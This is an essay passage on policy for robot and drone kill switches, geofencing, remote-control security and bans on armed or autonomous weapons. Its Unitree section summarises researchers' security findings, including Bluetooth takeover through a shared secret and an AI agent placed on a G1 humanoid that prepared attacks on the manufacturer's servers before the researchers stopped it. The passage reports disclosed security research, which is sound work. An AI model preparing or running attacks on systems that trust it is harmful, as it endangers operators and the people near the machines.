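The European Parliament (2017) resolution on robotics, best known for its proposed register, also mentions kill switches. An annex tells designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives", but does not say who should be able to use them. The clause is part of a code of conduct that the annex calls voluntary, so a designer could ignore it without breaking the law. The same annex tells users that they may not modify a robot to work as a weapon.

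Europe's binding rules come from machinery law, which aims to prevent accidents. The existing directive requires controls for an emergency stop and a normal stop, and the 2025 standard for industrial robots follows it on the normal stop, according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy. A new EU regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Where autonomous mobile machines need a supervisor, it requires a function that lets that person stop the machine remotely, start it, or move it to a safe position. It also requires machines to collect evidence of tampering with software that matters for safety, which could help investigators. But the supervisor normally works for whoever uses the machine, so the law does not give victims or police their own way to stop it.

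Standards bodies have not yet settled how a humanoid should stop. ISO, the international standards organisation, has a committee draft on industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a components manufacturer that takes part. A guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) found that ISO had published none of five texts relevant to humanoids and other legged robots. European manufacturers will probably have to comply with the new regulation before they have a standard that explains how.

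On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed an ethics standard that would require humanoids to have a one-touch control for turning off their "emotional mode" (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The control could easily be mistaken for an emergency stop, but its purpose is to keep people from becoming too attached to a machine that simulates affection. The standard is one of nine that the ministry plans to make mandatory. Rules on emergency stops would fit better in those of the nine that cover electrical and mechanical safety.

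### Geofencing and its withdrawal

Geofencing is software that keeps a machine out of set areas. DJI's version compared a drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot near a restricted area, and stopped the drone from flying into it (Fortune, 2015). DJI introduced the system in 2013 and added zones after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. No American law required DJI to block flights.

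On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the block in the United States. Its apps now show the FAA's map, and most former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can still fly. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, France, Germany and other European countries in 2024. The company argued that regulators now publish proper maps, that Remote ID makes offenders easier to trace, and that the operator should have final responsibility.

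The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires. But the collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones, so the old system had failed to prevent it. Engadget reported that the drone may not have been broadcasting its identity and that the FBI would need "investigative means" to find the pilot. By the end of the month prosecutors had charged a man, who agreed to plead guilty.

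Geofencing was better at stopping careless pilots than determined ones. By 2017 people were selling software that removed DJI's limits, and home-built drones never had any. DJI's map of restricted zones covered airports, prisons and government buildings, but not the homes of people with violent former husbands. A manufacturer could let people add their homes, but stalkers could then use the map to find them, and enough private zones could close a whole town to drones. Still, most of the harassers caught by police do not seem to have been skilled engineers. A temporary court-ordered zone around a victim's house, sent only to the drones of the person named in the order, might have stopped some of them.

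### When somebody else takes the controls

Anyone who steals the key to a robot's remote switch can use the switch. If every robot of one model accepts the same key, a single theft could let someone stop all of them at once, including those lifting patients out of bed.

Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoid and four-legged robots around the world, had several security failures in 2025. Early that year two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found an undocumented remote-access service in its Go1 robot dog. Anyone with the service's key could find connected robots and take control of them. Unitree shut the service down after the researchers publicly disclosed it.

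Later that year, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, described weaknesses in Unitree's G1 humanoid. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot through the feature that connects it to Wi-Fi. Every robot used the same secret to protect that feature, and two other humanoids and two robot dogs had the same flaw. The researchers told Unitree before they published, and the company said at the end of September that it had fixed most of the problems.

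They also found that the G1 connected to outside servers within seconds of starting up, without telling its owner. In a ten-minute recording it sent a report every five minutes on its battery, joints, movement and software. The researchers warn that the robot could be used for spying, since it has cameras and microphones, but they could not confirm that any sound or pictures left the building. A longer report by Mayoral-Vilches, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), calls the evidence "unequivocal", though on audio and video it claims only a capability. The data rates leave a question open. A report of about 4,600 bytes every 300 seconds needs

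4,600 × 8 / 300 ≈ 123 bits per second,

but the researchers measured about 1.03 million bits per second on the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much, and do not explain the difference.

In another test, the researchers installed an AI agent on the robot to look for ways to attack the manufacturer's servers. The agent prepared attacks, but the researchers did not let it carry them out. The danger is plausible because the servers already trust the robot. But Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent, and the paper concludes that robots need AI security tools of this kind.

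These studies did not test a kill switch, but they are relevant because Unitree had failed to protect simpler features. The researchers still rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so other manufacturers may do worse. A safer design would put the stop command on a separate chip that can do nothing else, with a different key for each robot. Somebody who stole one key could then stop only that robot and could not steer it.

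### When the holder abuses it

Even a perfectly secure kill switch gives power to whoever is meant to hold it. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains made by Newag contained code that locked them after they had spent time at competitors' workshops, which the code identified by GPS position. Newag denied writing it. If the researchers are right, Newag used a hidden kill switch against its own customers, who at first thought their trains had broken down.

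Whoever can stop a machine remotely may also be in another country. In 2025 the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested a Chinese electric bus inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach it. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer, Yutong, could in theory stop the bus remotely, because it had access to the battery and power controls for updates and diagnosis. There was no sign that Yutong had ever done this.

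The United States has responded to such fears by restricting imports. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of unacceptable security risks. New models on the list cannot get the approval they generally need for sale or import. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) called this a ban, but it does not address access to robots that Americans already own. The French article's headline suggests the restrictions could speed up a move to AI that runs on the robot itself. That would reduce foreign manufacturers' control but also leave fewer connections through which anyone could stop a dangerous robot.

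Governments may be more tempted than companies to abuse a kill switch. In August 2011 San Francisco's rail operator cut off mobile phone service in some of its stations to prevent a protest against a police shooting. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government that can turn off every private robot could ground the drones that journalists use to film its police, or stop the delivery machines in a rebellious city. It would surely exempt its own robots, which would worsen the danger that critics of state robots fear most, a government that no longer needs its people's cooperation.

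California's phone laws offer a model for limiting this power. After the San Francisco shutdown, the state required officials to get a court order before interrupting phone service, except in emergencies. When it made kill switches compulsory on new smartphones in 2014, it applied the same rule to government requests to use them. A similar law for robots could require a judge to approve each order and specify the machine or small area it covers. Police facing an attack cannot wait for a hearing, so they might be allowed to stop a robot for an hour without approval, then have to release it unless a judge extended the stop.

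Splitting the key would help if officials ignored the judge. Suppose that five bodies each hold a part, including a court, a regulator and a civil liberties group, and that any three can send the command together. Suppose also that each has a 5 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure in a year. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent,

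compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. If police can reach each holder quickly 80 per cent of the time, they can assemble three of them in 94 per cent of emergencies. The weak point is the assumption that the holders act independently. A government that has captured the courts can probably capture the regulator too.

A public log would make it harder to use a kill switch secretly. Engineers could design robots to obey a stop command only if it came with proof that an independent log had recorded it. The log could hide the details of a police operation for a few days, but if somebody stopped 40,000 machines, everyone would be able to see that immediately. The log would not get the machines running again, and publicity restrains only a government that can still be embarrassed.

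The same tools could limit the state's own robots. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline only for short periods, usually a year, so a king who wanted to keep an army had to keep summoning Parliament. Police and army robots could likewise need a permit that only the legislature can renew. A permit lasting several months would not stop a coup that takes a weekend, and a ruler who controls the workshops might remove the chips. But he would have to remove them from thousands of machines in advance, and the technicians doing the work would know what he was planning.

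### Promises and laws against armed robots

In October 2022 the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look for technical features that would reduce the risk of robots being armed. The companies did not object to technology that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

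The pledge has no inspectors or penalties. It also cannot bind competitors that have not signed it, such as Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog appeared at an American army trade show in 2021 with a rifle on its back. In 2024 Chinese soldiers demonstrated a rifle-carrying robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia. It looked like a Unitree model, though the company said it did not sell to the army. The robot may still have been Unitree's, since anyone can buy one from a shop and bolt on a gun. The pledge usefully keeps armed robots out of the signatories' catalogues, but it gives them little control after a sale.

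Laws can restrict what buyers do with a robot. In 2018 Congress made it illegal to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA has authorised it, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Several states also ban armed drones. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch, would have banned making, selling or operating any robot with a weapon mounted on it, including robots on the ground. It made exceptions for the armed forces and their suppliers and for police bomb disposal. It would also have made it illegal to threaten or harass someone with a robot, armed or not. Legislators did not pass it in that session. California considered a similar ban in 2024.

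The clause on harassment may be the most useful part for victims. A stalker's drone usually carries only a camera, so a ban on armed robots does not cover it.

### The talks on a treaty

Daniel Suarez ended the 2013 talk that Amara transcribed by calling for a worldwide ban on developing and deploying robots that decide for themselves to kill. He said that treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, though imperfect, had largely worked. He also wanted the United States to make permanent a 2012 Pentagon directive, which he said required a human in every lethal decision. His description overstated the directive, which asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

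Thirteen years later, governments still have not begun to negotiate such a ban. The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. When they met in Geneva in November 2026, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

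On 21 November the parties agreed on a compromise. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC (2026)), and Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

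Even a strong treaty of this kind would not cover most of the attacks that investigators have had to trace. The convention deals with armed conflict, so it would not normally apply to police at a demonstration or to a man attacking his neighbour. The UN describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so the ban would not have covered the attacks in Caracas and on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which had human operators. It would have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but only if Russia had joined the treaty.

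### People who ignore a ban

Suarez accepted that autocratic governments and criminals would "undoubtedly" build killer robots anyway, and asked democracies not to join them. One objection is that a ban restrains only those who obey it, and a democracy facing an enemy with autonomous drones may decide that complying is too dangerous. In 2025 five countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which they had joined in safer times.

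A ban can still hinder people who intend to break it, because it gives police a reason to act early. In late 1994 Japanese police found traces linked to the nerve gas sarin near a compound of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, but no Japanese law specifically prohibited making it. The cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and parliament outlawed its production the following month. The Massachusetts bill would similarly make it an offence to mount a gun on a robot, so police could act before the weapon was used, provided they found out about it.

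Bans also reduce supply, because a company that wants to sell robots openly will not usually risk making illegal ones. An attacker then has to build his own or find a smuggler. This hinders mass production, which was Stuart Russell's main concern, far more than it hinders someone who needs only one drone.

A ban could make attribution easier or harder. If most governments gave up autonomous attack drones, investigators who found the wreckage of one would have fewer suspects. But a government that kept such drones in breach of a treaty would have more reason to hide them, to copy another country's design, and to deny responsibility after an attack. Without inspections, which the talks have barely begun to consider, other states might not know to suspect that government.
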